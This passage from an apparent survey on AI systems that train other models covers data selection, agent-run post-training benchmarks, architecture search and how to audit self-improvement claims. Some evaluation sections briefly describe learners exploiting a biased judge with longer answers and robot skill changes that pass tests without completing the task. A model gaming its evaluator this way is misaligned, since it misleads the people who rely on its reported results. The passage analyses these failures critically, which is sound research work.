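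Although a programming language is in principle a very long menu, nobody had to list the programs in advance or judge them worth trying. A stronger objection is that an agent may not use the freedom it has. An agent with access to the whole recipe may spend its entire budget on the learning rate, so the evidence has to be a record of what it changed rather than what it was allowed to change.

### Learning from results or trying many times

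An agent could write 100 recipes at once, run them all and keep the one with the highest development score. That recipe may be a real improvement, but the agent has learned nothing from the results. This could still count as a single round under Li and colleagues' criteria, because an AI proposes the changes and feedback determines which one is kept.

*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) examines how researchers test claims of recursive self-improvement and describes two useful controls. The first uses the same computing budget without the improvement loop, for instance to sample many candidates and keep the best. The second runs the loop with shuffled feedback, so that the agent sees scores belonging to other recipes. If the agent still produces equally good learners, it was not using the scores.

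They also calculated how much apparent progress luck can produce. Assume that none of N new recipes is any better than the first, and that each development score contains an independent random error with standard deviation σ. A loop that accepts every new high score then gives, on average:

```
accepted changes = 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(N+1)
reported gain    = σ × (the expected highest of N+1 standard normal draws)
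```

For 99 new recipes, that gives 4.2 accepted changes and a gain of 2.51σ. With an error of 1.1 points, roughly the error of a score on 1,000 development photographs, the developer would see four false improvements totaling 2.8 points. In a real project every recipe is scored on the same photographs, so the errors partly cancel and the false gain tends to be smaller.

### A test outside the trainer's control

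A held-out set removes this false gain on average. It does not remove errors that the final grader shares with the judge used during development. Chen and colleagues express this as:

```
measured gain − true gain = λ × (rise in the development judge's bias)     on average
```

λ is how strongly the final grader shares the development judge's bias. Suppose the trainer rewards the learner with a judge that overrates long answers. The answers grow longer, until the judge overrates them by 5 points more than it did at the start. If the same judge marks the final test, λ is 1 and the result is 5 points too high, even on questions that neither the trainer nor the learner has seen. A grader with 40% of the same bias adds 2 points, and a program that checks each answer against a known solution adds none.

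Using a different model as the final grader may not be enough. Chen and colleagues cite a self-play study in which a model's own judge accepted more and more of its answers while their accuracy, measured against hidden solutions, stayed the same. Judges from other model families accepted some of the same wrong answers. They also cite a robotics study in which changes to a robot's skills kept passing their tests, but the robot never completed the task itself.

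Many published results do not clearly meet this standard. Chen and colleagues examined 90 studies that described their own systems as recursive self-improvement and found that 60% evaluated the result on tasks that were not used for any selection. That figure is probably too high, because it relies mostly on a language model's reading of the papers. In a random sample that a person coded independently, the share was 45%.

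### Who set the goal

A trainer could meet all these conditions while pursuing a goal it had no part in choosing. Existing classifications tend to obscure this. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) sorts 1,250 papers by what the system improves and who checks the improvement. The system may improve its behaviour in use, its parameters through training, its evaluator, or the research process. A person may review each change, people may audit an automatic signal, or the system may validate and apply its changes with no human review. Most of the papers combine an automatic signal with human auditing.

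The survey acknowledges that both axes take the objective as given. Its closest example of a closed loop is a system that ran four rounds of post-training with no person involved, but people had still specified its objective. Older work on automated machine learning has the same gap. *A General Recipe for Automated Machine Learning in Practice* (2023), a review of the field, found that most articles concentrate on choosing models and tuning their settings, and that only two of those it examined covered how to formulate the task.

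On a strict view, this gap means that the AI is not running the training, because running it means deciding what the learner will become. A trainer chooses between recipes according to some goal or test, so if people supply the goal, they have decided which recipe will win. The trainer is then a tool for carrying out their decision, however much code it writes. Ada Lovelace made a similar point in 1843, when she wrote that Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a planned mechanical computer, had no pretensions "to originate anything".

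Letting the trainer choose its own goal does not obviously help, because it needs some standard for choosing. Koch calls this the evaluative lock. If the trainer uses its old criterion to approve a new one, the change still depends on the old one, and using a different criterion raises the question of where that one came from. This regress seems either to end with a person who chose the criterion or never to end.

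In *Eliminating Meta Optimization Through Self-Referential Meta Learning*, Kirsch and Schmidhuber (2022) tried to reduce the human design involved in training. They observed that systems which learn how to learn usually still need a person to design the process that improves the learning algorithm. They therefore built a network that rewrites all of its own parameters, and they replaced the designed optimiser with a simple rule that gives more computing time to versions that receive more reward. On a choice between two levers, one of which always gave a reward, the network found the right policy after about 40 modifications, no faster than a search that changed parameters at random. On the harder task of balancing a pole, it improved faster than the random search. The human role was very small, but people still chose the tasks and the rewards, and Kirsch and Schmidhuber left open whether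 their rule is itself a minimal optimiser.

The main reply to the strict view is that human researchers also work toward goals set by others. Hugging Face's staff ran the training of SmolLM3, and that would still be true if a manager had given them the target size, benchmarks and budget. If working toward a given goal disqualified the trainer, very few employees would count as having run a training project. Turing (1950) replied similarly to a variant of Lovelace's objection, asking who can be certain that their own original work did not grow out of what they had been taught.

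Also, the regress establishes only that every choice relies on some criterion that stays fixed while the choice is made. It does not follow that one criterion, set by people, stays fixed through all choices. Koch allows for the standard used in one episode to be revised in the next.

A defender of the strict view can answer that a good employee, unlike current systems, may notice that the benchmark has stopped measuring anything useful and ask for a different one. Chen, Wang and Qu describe the corresponding failure as frame lock-in, where a system with honest feedback and steady progress keeps pursuing an objective that is no longer worthwhile. The system can't detect this from its own scores, because they measure progress towards that objective. Koch's classification lists no uncontroversial example of a current AI system revising its own criterion.

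This is the best argument on the strict side, but it identifies a further ability that a trainer might have to some degree. Part of that ability can already be measured. The survey cites a benchmark of 1,099 research proposals on which twelve leading models tended to overrate the proposals' soundness. Judging a proposed goal is easier to test than coming up with a worthwhile one or noticing that a goal is no longer useful, for which the survey identifies no established measure.

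The graded view therefore seems better. On this view, every trainer works within limits, and cases differ in how much those limits leave open. An agent told to "pick one of these four learning rates" has almost nothing left to decide, while one told to "make this base model as good at mathematics as you can in ten hours" can choose the data, the objective and the order of the stages. The strict view puts both assignments in the same class, but the difference matters in practice because a person can inspect four learning rates beforehand but cannot foresee every dataset or reward that an agent might write.

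Grading AI involvement on a single scale can hide which decisions the AI made. *AutoML to Date and Beyond* (Karmaker, 2020) ranks automated machine learning systems on seven levels by how much of the work they take over. Two systems could rank at a similar level even though one chooses the data and the other chooses the architecture. Li and colleagues avoid this problem for the Darwin Gödel Machine by listing what people and the AI each contributed, which also shows who set the goal. People supplied the first agent, its tools, the benchmarks and the rule for selecting parents, and the AI supplied the successive redesigns.

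### A borderline case

In an invented example, a phone company wants a small model that answers customers' questions about their bills. It assigns the work to an agent built on a much larger language model and provides a base model with 1 billion parameters, 50,000 old support conversations, 500 development questions and two days on one machine. The agent may not change the architecture. The company withholds another 500 questions from the agent and has a billing program check the answers.

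The agent runs 40 recipes. After reading the learner's mistakes, it removes conversations that predate a price change and writes 5,000 practice questions about refunds. It also adds a stage of reinforcement learning with a reward it programs itself. An engineer restarts the machine twice. The agent's best learner scores 64% on the hidden questions, compared with 52% for the company's first recipe.

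The agent is distinct from the learner and changed it through the training recipe. The engineer's restarts don't count against the agent because they altered no training decision. The agent changed the data and the learning rule in code, so the locked architecture limits what it could redesign but doesn't disqualify it. The company controlled the final test, and a program marked it. The 12-point gain is nearly four times its standard error, so luck is an unlikely explanation. The company set the goal, which it only needs to disclose.

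It is harder to tell whether the agent learned from its results. Suppose the company has the same agent write 40 recipes in advance, without seeing any scores, and picks the one that does best on the development questions. The learner trained with that recipe gets 61% on the hidden set. Three-quarters of the gain was therefore available without giving the agent feedback, and the remaining 3 points are about as large as the standard error of the difference. If the two scores are treated as independent, the company would need about 4,700 hidden questions to reduce that error to 1 point. It would also have to repeat both procedures several times, because a single run of either could do well by chance.

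On the strict view, the agent doesn't qualify because the company told it what to build. Under Li and colleagues' criteria, it fails because the billing model never becomes the starting point for another round. On the graded view, the verdict depends on whether the 3 points hold up. If they do, the agent ran the learner's post-training within a given goal and architecture. If they don't, it wrote some good recipes, and the winner was chosen by development score.

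## Choosing and generating the training data

The phone company's agent changed its learner's data by removing conversations from before a price change and writing 5,000 practice questions. Researchers have built AI trainers for both jobs. Some use gradients from the training process to calculate how much each example helps. Others are language-model agents that read a learner's mistakes and write new examples.

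### Which examples help

Fan and colleagues' trainer learned by trial and error which examples to drop. Its reward depended on how quickly a learner improved, which doesn't reveal which examples were responsible. Calculus can supply that information. Give each example in a batch a weight wᵢ, with the weights adding up to 1, and let gᵢ be the gradient of the learner's loss on example i. One training step is then:

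```
θ′ = θ − η ( w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + wₙgₙ )
```

Raising wᵢ slightly moves the new parameters θ′ in the direction −gᵢ. Write d for the gradient of the development loss at θ′. By the chain rule, the effect of the weight on the development loss is:

```
∂L_dev(θ′) / ∂wᵢ  =  d · ∂θ′/∂wᵢ  =  −η ( d · gᵢ )
```

If d · gᵢ is positive, extra weight on the example lowers the development loss. An example should therefore gain weight when its gradient points the same way as the development gradient, and lose weight when it points the opposite way. Researchers call the derivative of the development loss with respect to an example's weight a meta-gradient, because it is a gradient for a training decision rather than for the learner's parameters.

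Suppose a cat-and-dog classifier has only two parameters, and a batch contains two photographs with a weight of 0.5 each. Photograph A shows a cat with the label "cat", and its gradient is (2, 1). Photograph B shows a dog with the wrong label "cat", and its gradient is (−1, 1). After a step with learning rate 0.1, the gradient on the development photographs is (1, 0.5). Then:

```
A:  d · g = 1×2 + 0.5×1 = 2.5          ∂L_dev/∂w = −0.25
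B:  d · g = 1×(−1) + 0.5×1 = −0.5      ∂L_dev/∂w = +0.05
```

A should gain weight and B should lose it. To keep the total at 1, the trainer can give each example a score sᵢ and set wᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σ exp(sⱼ). The derivative for a score compares the example with the weighted average of its batch:

```
∂L_dev/∂sᵢ = −η wᵢ ( d·gᵢ − Σⱼ wⱼ d·gⱼ )
```

The average here is 1, so the derivatives are −0.075 for A and +0.075 for B. Moving each score against its derivative with a step size of 4 gives scores of 0.3 and −0.3, and weights of 0.65 and 0.35. B now has less weight, even though nobody told the trainer that its label was wrong. To a first approximation, a training step with these weights lowers the development loss by 0.14, compared with 0.10 for equal weights.

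The value of an example also depends on what the learner can already do. Once the classifier gets photograph A right with near certainty, A's gradient is close to zero, so the weight given to A hardly matters.

### Rating documents and mixing sources

*DataRater* (Calian, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) applied this rule to the text used to train language models. Its trainer is a 50-million-parameter network that scores documents. The meta-gradient adjusts the network's parameters, so the network can also score documents it was not trained on. The researchers used eight 400-million-parameter language models as practice learners and periodically restarted them so that the scores would suit different stages of training.

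They also looked further ahead than one step. Over two steps, a weight used in the first also affects the gradients in the second, which adds a matrix H of second derivatives of the training loss:

```
effect of a first-step weight on the loss after step two:   −η d · ( I − ηH ) gᵢ
```

Here d is the development gradient after the second step and I is the identity matrix. Calculations with H take a lot of memory. Calian and colleagues tried looking one, two, four and eight steps ahead, and found that two steps worked about as well as four or eight.

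Once trained, the DataRater scores the documents and discards the lowest-rated share. The best share to discard depended on how clean the collection was. It was 10% for C4 (a carefully filtered set of web pages), 50% for a less filtered version of C4, and 75% for the Pile (a large mixed collection). The researchers found these shares using a learner with 50 million parameters, and the same shares remained the best of the five tested for learners with up to 1 billion parameters.

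Filtering with the DataRater improved 73 of 84 results across three datasets, four model sizes and seven measures. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on the filtered Pile scored 46.2% on a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages, compared with 41.5% without filtering. On C4, the same score rose only from 50.3% to 50.8%. At best, filtering reduced the computing needed to match the unfiltered result by 46.6%, even after counting the computing used to rate the documents. Training the DataRater took 58.4% as much computing as training one 1-billion-parameter model. Even with the largest saving, it therefore reduces total computing only if it filters data for at least two such models.

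The documents the rater scored lowest included garbled text, scanning errors, tables of numbers and private security keys. It also gave low ratings to text in languages other than English. The development data came from the Pile, which is over 97% English, so text in other languages did little to reduce the development loss. Calian and colleagues warn that a rater can amplify biases in its development data in this way. When they used human-curated conversations as the target instead, the ratings shifted towards forums and podcasts.

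DoReMi makes a coarser decision: what share of the training text to take from each source. Developers had been setting these shares by intuition, or by training as many as thousands of models on different mixtures. Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, needed only two small ones. The first, the reference model, trains on the default mixture. The second, the proxy, trains while the shares αᵢ change in response to its losses:

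```
excess lossᵢ = proxy's loss on source i − reference model's loss on source i     (at least 0)
αᵢ ← αᵢ × exp( excess lossᵢ ),  then rescale so that the shares add up to 1
```

If two sources have equal shares and excess losses of 0.4 and 0.1, the new shares are 57% and 43%. Without subtracting the reference model's loss, the share of text that is hard for any model to predict, such as random characters, would keep growing. A large model is then trained using each source's average share over the run.

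DoReMi used two models of 280 million parameters to choose a mixture of the Pile's 22 sources for a model with 8 billion. It raised the share of general web pages from 11% to 61% and cut the two largest collections of scientific papers from 21% to under 1%, which fits Hugging Face's warning about training on such papers. The larger model's average accuracy on five question-answering and text-completion tests was 6.5 points higher than with the default mixture, and it reached the default mixture's final accuracy after 75,000 steps instead of 200,000. Choosing the mixture took 8% as much computing as training the larger model.

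However, the result depended on the proxy. A proxy with 1 billion parameters gave more weight to a different collection of web pages, and the large learner improved less when trained on the resulting mixture. People had also defined the sources that DoReMi weighted. On another dataset with only eight sources, one round of DoReMi did no better than giving each source an equal share. A second round, which started from the first round's mixture, did as well as shares that other developers had tuned on the same tests used for the comparison.

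### A network that invents its examples

Both methods choose from existing text. In *Generative Teaching Networks*, Such, Rawal and colleagues (2019) used meta-gradients to create the training data. A generator turns random numbers and a label into an image. A new learner trains on 32 batches of these images, then takes a test on real ones. With φ for the generator's parameters and β for its learning rate, the generator's update is:

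```
φ′ = φ − β ∇φ L_real( θ₃₂(φ) )
```

θ₃₂(φ) is the learner after 32 steps on generated images, so the gradient has to pass back through all 32. The objective is quite different from a GAN's. A GAN rewards images that resemble real ones, while this generator is rewarded only if its images teach the learner to classify real ones.

The generator's images of handwritten digits were mostly readable but unrealistic. Its colour images were unrecognisable to people, yet learners improved faster on them than on real photographs. For the digits, 32 training steps on generated images produced a more accurate learner than 32 steps on real ones. The best version also learned the order in which to present the images.

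Such and colleagues wanted a quick way to compare many architectures. They trained each of 800 candidates briefly on generated images, then trained the most promising one fully on real photographs. The search took 0.67 days on one graphics processor, compared with 10 days for a search that used real photographs throughout. The winning architectures had errors of 3.84% and 3.88% respectively, a difference within the variation between repeated runs.

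The generator used real labelled images to calculate its loss, so it compressed an existing dataset into examples that trained a network faster. It could not have worked on a task that nobody had collected data for. Meta-gradients computed through many training steps are also unstable. Training kept diverging as the researchers added steps, until they rescaled the parameters of both networks.

### Agents that diagnose and write

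A meta-gradient can show that a document is unhelpful but not why. An agent can read a failed attempt to see what went wrong. If the learner fixed a bug but never submitted the fix, for instance, the agent can write training examples that include the submission. RSIBench-Data (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents do this when they control little except the data.

The learner is always Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base, a base model with 35 billion parameters. In each round the agent submits example conversations and picks training settings from an approved list:

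```
(dataₜ, settingsₜ) = agent( task description, results of earlier rounds )
learnerₜ = fine-tune( original base model, dataₜ, settingsₜ )
```

A fixed service fine-tunes the learner by training a small set of added parameters. Another service tests the learner and returns its score and records of what it did. Every round starts from the original base model. The agent has 16 hours and $500 for training fees, and at the end it submits its best checkpoint. It may not train the learner on test tasks or their answers.

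Meng and colleagues compared four agents: Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 from Anthropic, and GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra from OpenAI. Three of the six benchmarks test the learner on repairing real software (the SWE-bench family). The other three cover command-line work (Terminal-Bench 2.0), graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) and competition mathematics (AIME 2026). The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

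| Benchmark | Untrained learner | Opus 4.8 | Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 12 | 46 | 35 | 33 | 42 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 7 | 5 | 22 | 15 | 6 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 0 | 2 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 1.1 | 10.1 | 5.6 | 20.2 | 12.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | 61 | 56 | 52 | 65 | 64 |
| AIME 2026 | 30 | 40.8 | 49.2 | 53.3 | 33.3 |

The submitted learner beat the untrained one in 20 of the 24 settings. The untrained learner was fairly easy to beat, since it was a base model that had not yet been taught to follow instructions or use tools. All four agents could also use Claude Opus 4.8 to write the worked solutions, so the submitted learner was partly imitating a much stronger model. The agents themselves chose which tasks the learner should see solved, which solutions to keep, and how to present them.

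Runs took a median of 6.55 hours and $62.51 in training fees, but costs varied widely. GPT-5.6 Terra spent $4.80 to get 64% on the science questions, while GPT-5.6 Sol spent $300.49 to get 9% on SWE-bench Pro.

A later attempt beat the agent's first valid one in 14 of the 24 settings, or 58.33%. Meng and colleagues take this as evidence that agents can improve their data by using feedback, but the figure is no higher than chance would produce. If the attempts in a run were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the first of n attempts would score best one time in n. Each run had at least two valid attempts, and the median was 4.5, so a later attempt would on average beat the first in at least 65% of runs, ignoring ties.

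The paper's other main statistic is that 18 of the 23 searches that continued past their best score (78.26%) ended with a lower one. The other five ended level with their best. None could have ended higher, because the best score is the highest of the run. The agents could submit an earlier checkpoint, so the later attempts mainly wasted money. On Terminal-Bench, agents spent between $24 and $97 after first reaching their best score.

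Individual runs are better evidence of what feedback can do. On AIME 2026, Sonnet 5's first eight valid datasets never got the learner above 15%, half the untrained model's score. The ninth reached 55%. That jump is too large to be luck, although it's unclear from the scores which of the agent's changes caused it. On SWE-bench Pro, GPT-5.6 Sol started with examples of successful repairs, then added examples of reviewing and submitting the work. Examples with an artificial closing step lowered the score from 8% to 7%, and examples with real submissions raised it to 9%. It makes sense that real submissions would work better, but with 100 tasks these differences are smaller than the sampling error.

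More thinking also seemed to help. At a higher reasoning setting, Sonnet 5 built a dataset of 149 records instead of 50 for SWE-bench Verified, and the final score rose from 35% to 52%. Training fees rose from $182 to $402. Meng and colleagues ran each version once, so part of the gain may be due to chance.

They also had an agent built on the model Kimi K2.6 train another copy of Kimi K2.6, which had already gone through post-training. Before this further training, the copy solved 33% of a set of SWE-bench Pro tasks. After the agent's first scored attempt, it solved only 8%, because the agent's conversion program had dropped the results of the copy's tool calls. The agent fixed this and lengthened the examples, which raised the score to 21%. Its best attempt, at 22%, was a deliberate test that trained the copy on one tiny example and barely changed it. A nearly unchanged copy should have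 scored close to 33%, so noise or a difference in how the tests ran may explain part of the shortfall. Even so, the agent found no data that improved a model as capable as itself.

These results do not show whether the gains extend to new questions, because the agents chose their checkpoints using the same tasks that produced the final scores. The scores were also noisy. On the command-line, science and mathematics benchmarks, a chosen checkpoint's final score differed from its score during the search by an average of 3.89 points. Sonnet 5's science learner, for example, scored 64% during the search and 52% in the final test.

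### A test on separate questions

In *Agentic Data Engineering for LLMs*, Ding, Shen and colleagues (2026) describe a system that splits the research between several agents, all built on GPT-5.6 Sol. A coordinator proposes a hypothesis, and a builder turns it into code. A fixed program then trains and tests the learner. An analyst interprets the results without knowing the hypothesis, and other agents record the findings for the next proposal. The final tests are kept separate from the development tests, and none of the agents see the final scores.

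The system worked on four tasks. In the first two, it chose 384 of 3,840 worked solutions for fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model, to improve the model's mathematics in one task and its programming in the other. The baseline was a single random selection of 384. In the third, it designed the reward for training a 500-million-parameter model on mathematics problems with reinforcement learning, and the baseline rewarded only correct final answers. In the fourth, it ordered the problems for the same small model, and the baseline was a random order. The model, the amount of training and the available examples stayed the same within each task.

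The table shows the percentage of held-out problems that the learner solved at least once in several tries, averaged over four tests. Each run made 5 or 15 attempts, and "best" means the one of three runs with the highest development score.

| Task | Baseline | 5 attempts: best run | 5 attempts: mean run | 15 attempts: best run | 15 attempts: mean run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data for mathematics | 59.7 | 65.6 | 61.9 | 63.7 | 61.8 |
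| Data for programming | 32.4 | 33.5 | 32.5 | 35.1 | 34.8 |
| Reward design | 12.5 | 14.9 | 14.5 | 15.5 | 14.9 |
| Order of problems | 12.5 | 14.0 | 14.2 | 14.4 | 14.5 |

The average score across runs beat the baseline on every task, though often only slightly. The programming result with 15 attempts is the most convincing, because all three runs scored between 34.5% and 35.1%.

The largest gain on any single test was 13.34 points, on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition. The learner solved 14 of the 30 problems instead of 10, where a problem counted as solved if any of 32 attempts was correct. The share of all its answers that were correct rose much less, from 11.2% to 14.9%. The 14 problems also came from the best of three runs. The other two solved 12 and 10, so the average gain was two problems.

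The reward task has a similar weakness. With the winning reward, the learner solved four of the 2024 AIME problems at least once, up from one, and got five of 960 answers right, up from two. This reward gave credit for good reasoning as well as correct answers, using the learner's other answers to the same problem as a check. Averaged over the four held-out tests, it increased the number of problems solved at least once but slightly reduced the share of correct answers. The winning order of problems cycled through levels of difficulty and paired easier problems with harder ones on the same subject. It raised the first measure by 1.9 points and the second by 0.3.

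Later gains on the development test did not always carry over to other tests. In the mathematics runs with 15 attempts, the average development score rose from 47.8% to 54.4% in the later part of the search. Over the same period, the score on the 2025 AIME fell from 46.7% to 41.1%, still above the baseline's 33.3%. An agent that saw only the development score could not have detected this decline. Ding and colleagues think the agents were overfitting to the development test, a form of selection bias, though the evidence is thin because each test has only 30 problems.

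Ding and colleagues also tested which parts of the system helped by removing them, using the mathematics data task. As a control for learning from feedback, one version wrote five strategies independently, without seeing any results. Its best learner scored 62.8% on the held-out tests, so just over half of the full system's 5.9-point gain was available without feedback. A version that saw scores but no analysis did worse, at 60.1%. Giving the planner the raw records raised this only to 60.6%, and a single agent that did all the jobs reached 63.0%.

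The full system's 65.6% suggests that agents need more than scores; they also need to interpret results and remember what they learned. However, each of these figures is the best of three runs. The full system's other two runs scored 60.5% and 59.6%, below the best run without feedback, so a repeat of the experiment could easily rank the versions differently.

In one programming run, a failed experiment proved useful. An agent noticed that the learner's unsuccessful answers tended to be long, so it replaced long training examples with shorter ones, and the development score fell from 44.9% to 42.8%. The score alone would not have suggested separating length from repetition, but another agent concluded that length itself might not be the problem. It replaced repetitive examples with less repetitive ones of similar length, and the score rose to 48.1%.

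### Gradients and agents compared

Gradient-based selection and agents suit different stages of training. DoReMi takes the equivalent of 8% of a training run and DataRater 58.4%, which is a lot when the run is large, but these methods need few or no full-size trials. An agent learns mainly by training a model and looking at the result. This is affordable in post-training, where the median RSIBench-Data run made between four and five attempts for about $63 in training fees, but it would be impractical for a base model that takes weeks to train. Ding and colleagues estimate that the agent's model calls cost another $62 to $89 for a run of five attempts, in addition to the cost of the graphics processors.

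An agent can change what an example teaches as well as how often the learner sees it. DataRater can rate an example and DoReMi can change a source's share of the data, but neither can find a fault in a conversion program or write a missing kind of example. Generative Teaching Networks can create examples, but only from an existing labelled dataset. Because an agent can change more, it can also do more damage, as Sonnet 5 did with its first eight mathematics datasets.

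The gradient methods look more reliable than the agents. DataRater improved 73 of 84 results, and DoReMi's mixture reduced the large learner's loss on all 22 sources, while the agents' results varied widely across benchmarks and runs. The comparison is not quite fair, because the gradient methods had the easier job of improving on unfiltered or roughly mixed text, while the agents had to teach skills such as repairing software. The two approaches could be compared directly on the task of choosing 384 solutions from 3,840, which a rater trained with meta-gradients could also do. Ding and colleagues compared their agents only with a random selection, so it is unclear whether reading the examples led the agents to a better selection than such a rater would have made.

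## Designing the architecture and the augmentation

The trainers that choose data mostly leave the learner's architecture unchanged. In neural architecture search, a program chooses the architecture, and researchers soon extended the method to data augmentation. In both cases the program chose from options that people had specified, and much simpler searches over similar options came surprisingly close to matching its results. Language-model agents can now edit the training code itself, so they no longer need a preset list of options, but it is less clear that they find better training recipes without one.

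### A network that proposes networks

Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, used one neural network, the controller, to design others. The controller describes a convolutional network one choice at a time: the height of a layer's filters, their width, their number, and which earlier layers feed into it. The computer builds the network, trains it on small colour photographs and measures its accuracy on a development set. That accuracy determines the controller's reward, R:

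```
φ′ = φ + η (R − b) ∇ log P(network; φ)
```

φ stands for the controller's parameters, P for the probability it gave to the choices it made, and b for the average reward of recent networks. If recent networks have averaged 85% and a new one reaches 90%, the update makes its choices more likely. If the new one reaches only 80%, the update makes them less likely.

Each layer had four possible filter heights, four widths and four numbers of filters, which makes 64 combinations. It could also take input from any earlier layer, and a network of 15 layers has 105 such possible connections:

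```
64^15 × 2^105  =  2^195  ≈  5 × 10^58 networks
```

The controller tried 12,800 network designs. The search used 800 graphics processors for two weeks, according to *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), a survey of the field. The best design, from a later version of the search, misclassified 4.47% of the test photographs. Zoph and Le then added filters to every layer themselves, which cut the error to 3.65%, 0.09 percentage points lower than that of a comparable network designed by people.

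### Training all the candidates together

Most of that computing went into training networks from scratch, only to discard them. Weight sharing avoids this by storing the parameters of all candidates in one large network, so a filter trained as part of one candidate can be reused in the next. The ENAS method kept the controller but used shared weights to estimate its rewards far more quickly.

*DARTS* (2018), short for differentiable architecture search, removed the controller as well. Where a designer would choose one operation for a position in the network, such as a small filter, a large filter or a direct connection, DARTS applies all of them and mixes the results:

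```
output = Σ pₒ · o(x)          pₒ = exp(αₒ) / Σ exp(α)
```

Each operation o has a score αₒ, which becomes a share by the same formula that gave training examples their weights. Scores of 0.9, 0.1 and −0.3 give shares of 57%, 26% and 17%. Because the shares vary smoothly, the architecture now has a gradient. The computer alternates between two steps, with w for the network's ordinary parameters:

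```
α′ = α − β ∇α L_dev( w − η ∇w L_train(w, α), α )
w′ = w − η ∇w L_train( w, α′ )
```

The first line adjusts the scores of operations with a meta-gradient, as DataRater does for documents. At the end, DARTS keeps only the operation with the largest share at each position and trains the resulting network from scratch.

The search takes about four days on one graphics processor, compared with 11,200 processor-days for Zoph and Le's. The faster search loses some accuracy. *Understanding and Robustifying Differentiable Architecture Search* (2019) notes that a single gradient step only approximates the fully trained network that the bilevel problem requires. The last step of the search is also crude. In the example above, it removes 43% of the mixture the network was trained with. DARTS also designs only a small block, or cell, and people decide how to stack the cells into a full network.

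### How close random search comes

DARTS also included a control that drew networks at random from the same set of possible cells and kept the one with the best development score. That network's test error was 3.29%, compared with 2.76% for DARTS, so using the gradient to search lowered the error by about half a percentage point.

Better random searches narrowed the gap. Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, tried random search with early stopping, which abandons candidates that start badly. It performed at least as well as ENAS on the field's two standard benchmarks, one for images and one for predicting text. Adding weight sharing improved it further. On the text benchmark it gave the best result of any architecture search up to then, and on images its average error was 2.85%, within 0.1 points of DARTS.

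*NAS Evaluation Is Frustratingly Hard* (Yang, Esperança and Carlucci, 2020) compared eight search methods with the average accuracy of networks drawn at random from each method's own search space, and many of the methods struggled to beat it. In the DARTS search space, nearly all networks had similar accuracy. How people had arranged the cells mattered more than which operations the search put inside them, and the training tricks had the largest effect.

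If a random network from a search space performs nearly as well as the best one, the people who defined the space did most of the design work by excluding networks that would have failed. The architecture may still matter a great deal, but the search contributed little.

This conclusion depends on the menu of designs being searched. In *Can weight sharing outperform random architecture search?*, Bender, Liu and colleagues (2020) tested progressively larger and harder menus for recognising and locating objects in pictures. Efficient search gave substantial gains over random search on some large, realistic tasks. A wider menu leaves more room for bad choices, so a search can help more.

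### Thirty-two zeros or two numbers

Augmentation went through the same cycle. *AutoAugment* (Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues, 2018) used a controller to write augmentation policies instead of architectures. A policy contains five sub-policies, and the computer picks one at random for each training picture. Each sub-policy applies two operations in order, each with a probability and a strength. One sub-policy the search found rotates the picture with probability 0.7 at strength 2, then shifts it sideways with probability 0.3 at strength 9.

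The researchers allowed 16 kinds of operation, 11 probabilities and 10 strengths. Five sub-policies of two operations make ten operations in all:

```
one operation:   16 × 11 × 10  =  1,760 possibilities
one policy:      1,760^10      ≈  2.9 × 10^32 possibilities
```

The controller sampled about 15,000 policies. Scoring each one meant training a small network on only 4,000 photographs, but the search still took about 5,000 processor-hours. The researchers combined the best five policies into one and used it to train larger networks on the full dataset. For one standard network, error on small colour photographs was 3.9% with ordinary flips and crops, 3.1% after adding cutout (which blanks out a square of each picture), and 2.6% with AutoAugment and cutout together. Policies assembled at random averaged 3.1%, so the search seemed to help in this case.

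A year later, *RandAugment* (Cubuk et al., 2019) replaced nearly all of it with two numbers, N and M. For each picture, the method picks N operations at random from a list of 14, with equal chances, and applies them all at strength M. A person can tune both numbers by trying a small grid of values. On the same photographs and network, the error was 2.7%. On ImageNet, a collection of over a million pictures, a standard network reached 77.6% accuracy with either method and 76.3% with neither. A much larger network reached 85.0% with RandAugment and 84.4% with the earlier method.

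RandAugment's experiments also showed that the best distortion strength rises with the size of the network and the number of training pictures. On ImageNet it was 9 for the standard network and 28 for the much larger one. AutoAugment's search took too much computation to run at full size, so it optimised its policy on a small network trained on 4,000 pictures. Such a network does best with mild distortions, so the policy was poorly suited to larger ones. RandAugment had only two numbers to tune, so its grid search took little enough computation to run on the real task. DoReMi's data mixtures had a weakness similar to AutoAugment's.

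This also helps explain why random policies did poorly in AutoAugment's own comparison but random operations did well in RandAugment. The random policies had random strengths that nobody adjusted to the learner, and strength appears to have mattered more than the exact choice and order of operations. The operations still came from a list of distortions that people already knew were useful for photographs.

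### ASI-Evolve: new layers, cleaner data and a different update

A language model can write an operation that no one listed in advance. *ASI-Evolve* (Xu, Mi and colleagues, 2026) applies this ability to architectures, data and learning algorithms. In each round, one agent reads earlier attempts and notes from the research literature, then writes a new program and explains the reason for it. Another component runs the program, and a second agent summarizes the logs in a short report for later rounds.

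The architecture task concerned attention, the part of a language model that lets each token use information from earlier ones. Standard attention compares every pair of tokens, so the computation it needs grows with the square of the text's length. Linear attention keeps a compressed summary instead, and its computation grows only in proportion to the length. The agents started from DeltaNet, a linear attention design by human researchers, and had to write complete new layers that kept this linear scaling.

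The system produced 1,350 candidate architectures over 1,773 rounds. It first tested them in models with about 20 million parameters, where a language-model judge's score counted alongside the benchmark results. In the next stage, at 340 million parameters, 105 candidates beat DeltaNet. Xu and colleagues then trained five of them at 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. All five use gates that adjust the balance between nearby words and the long-range summary, depending on the text.

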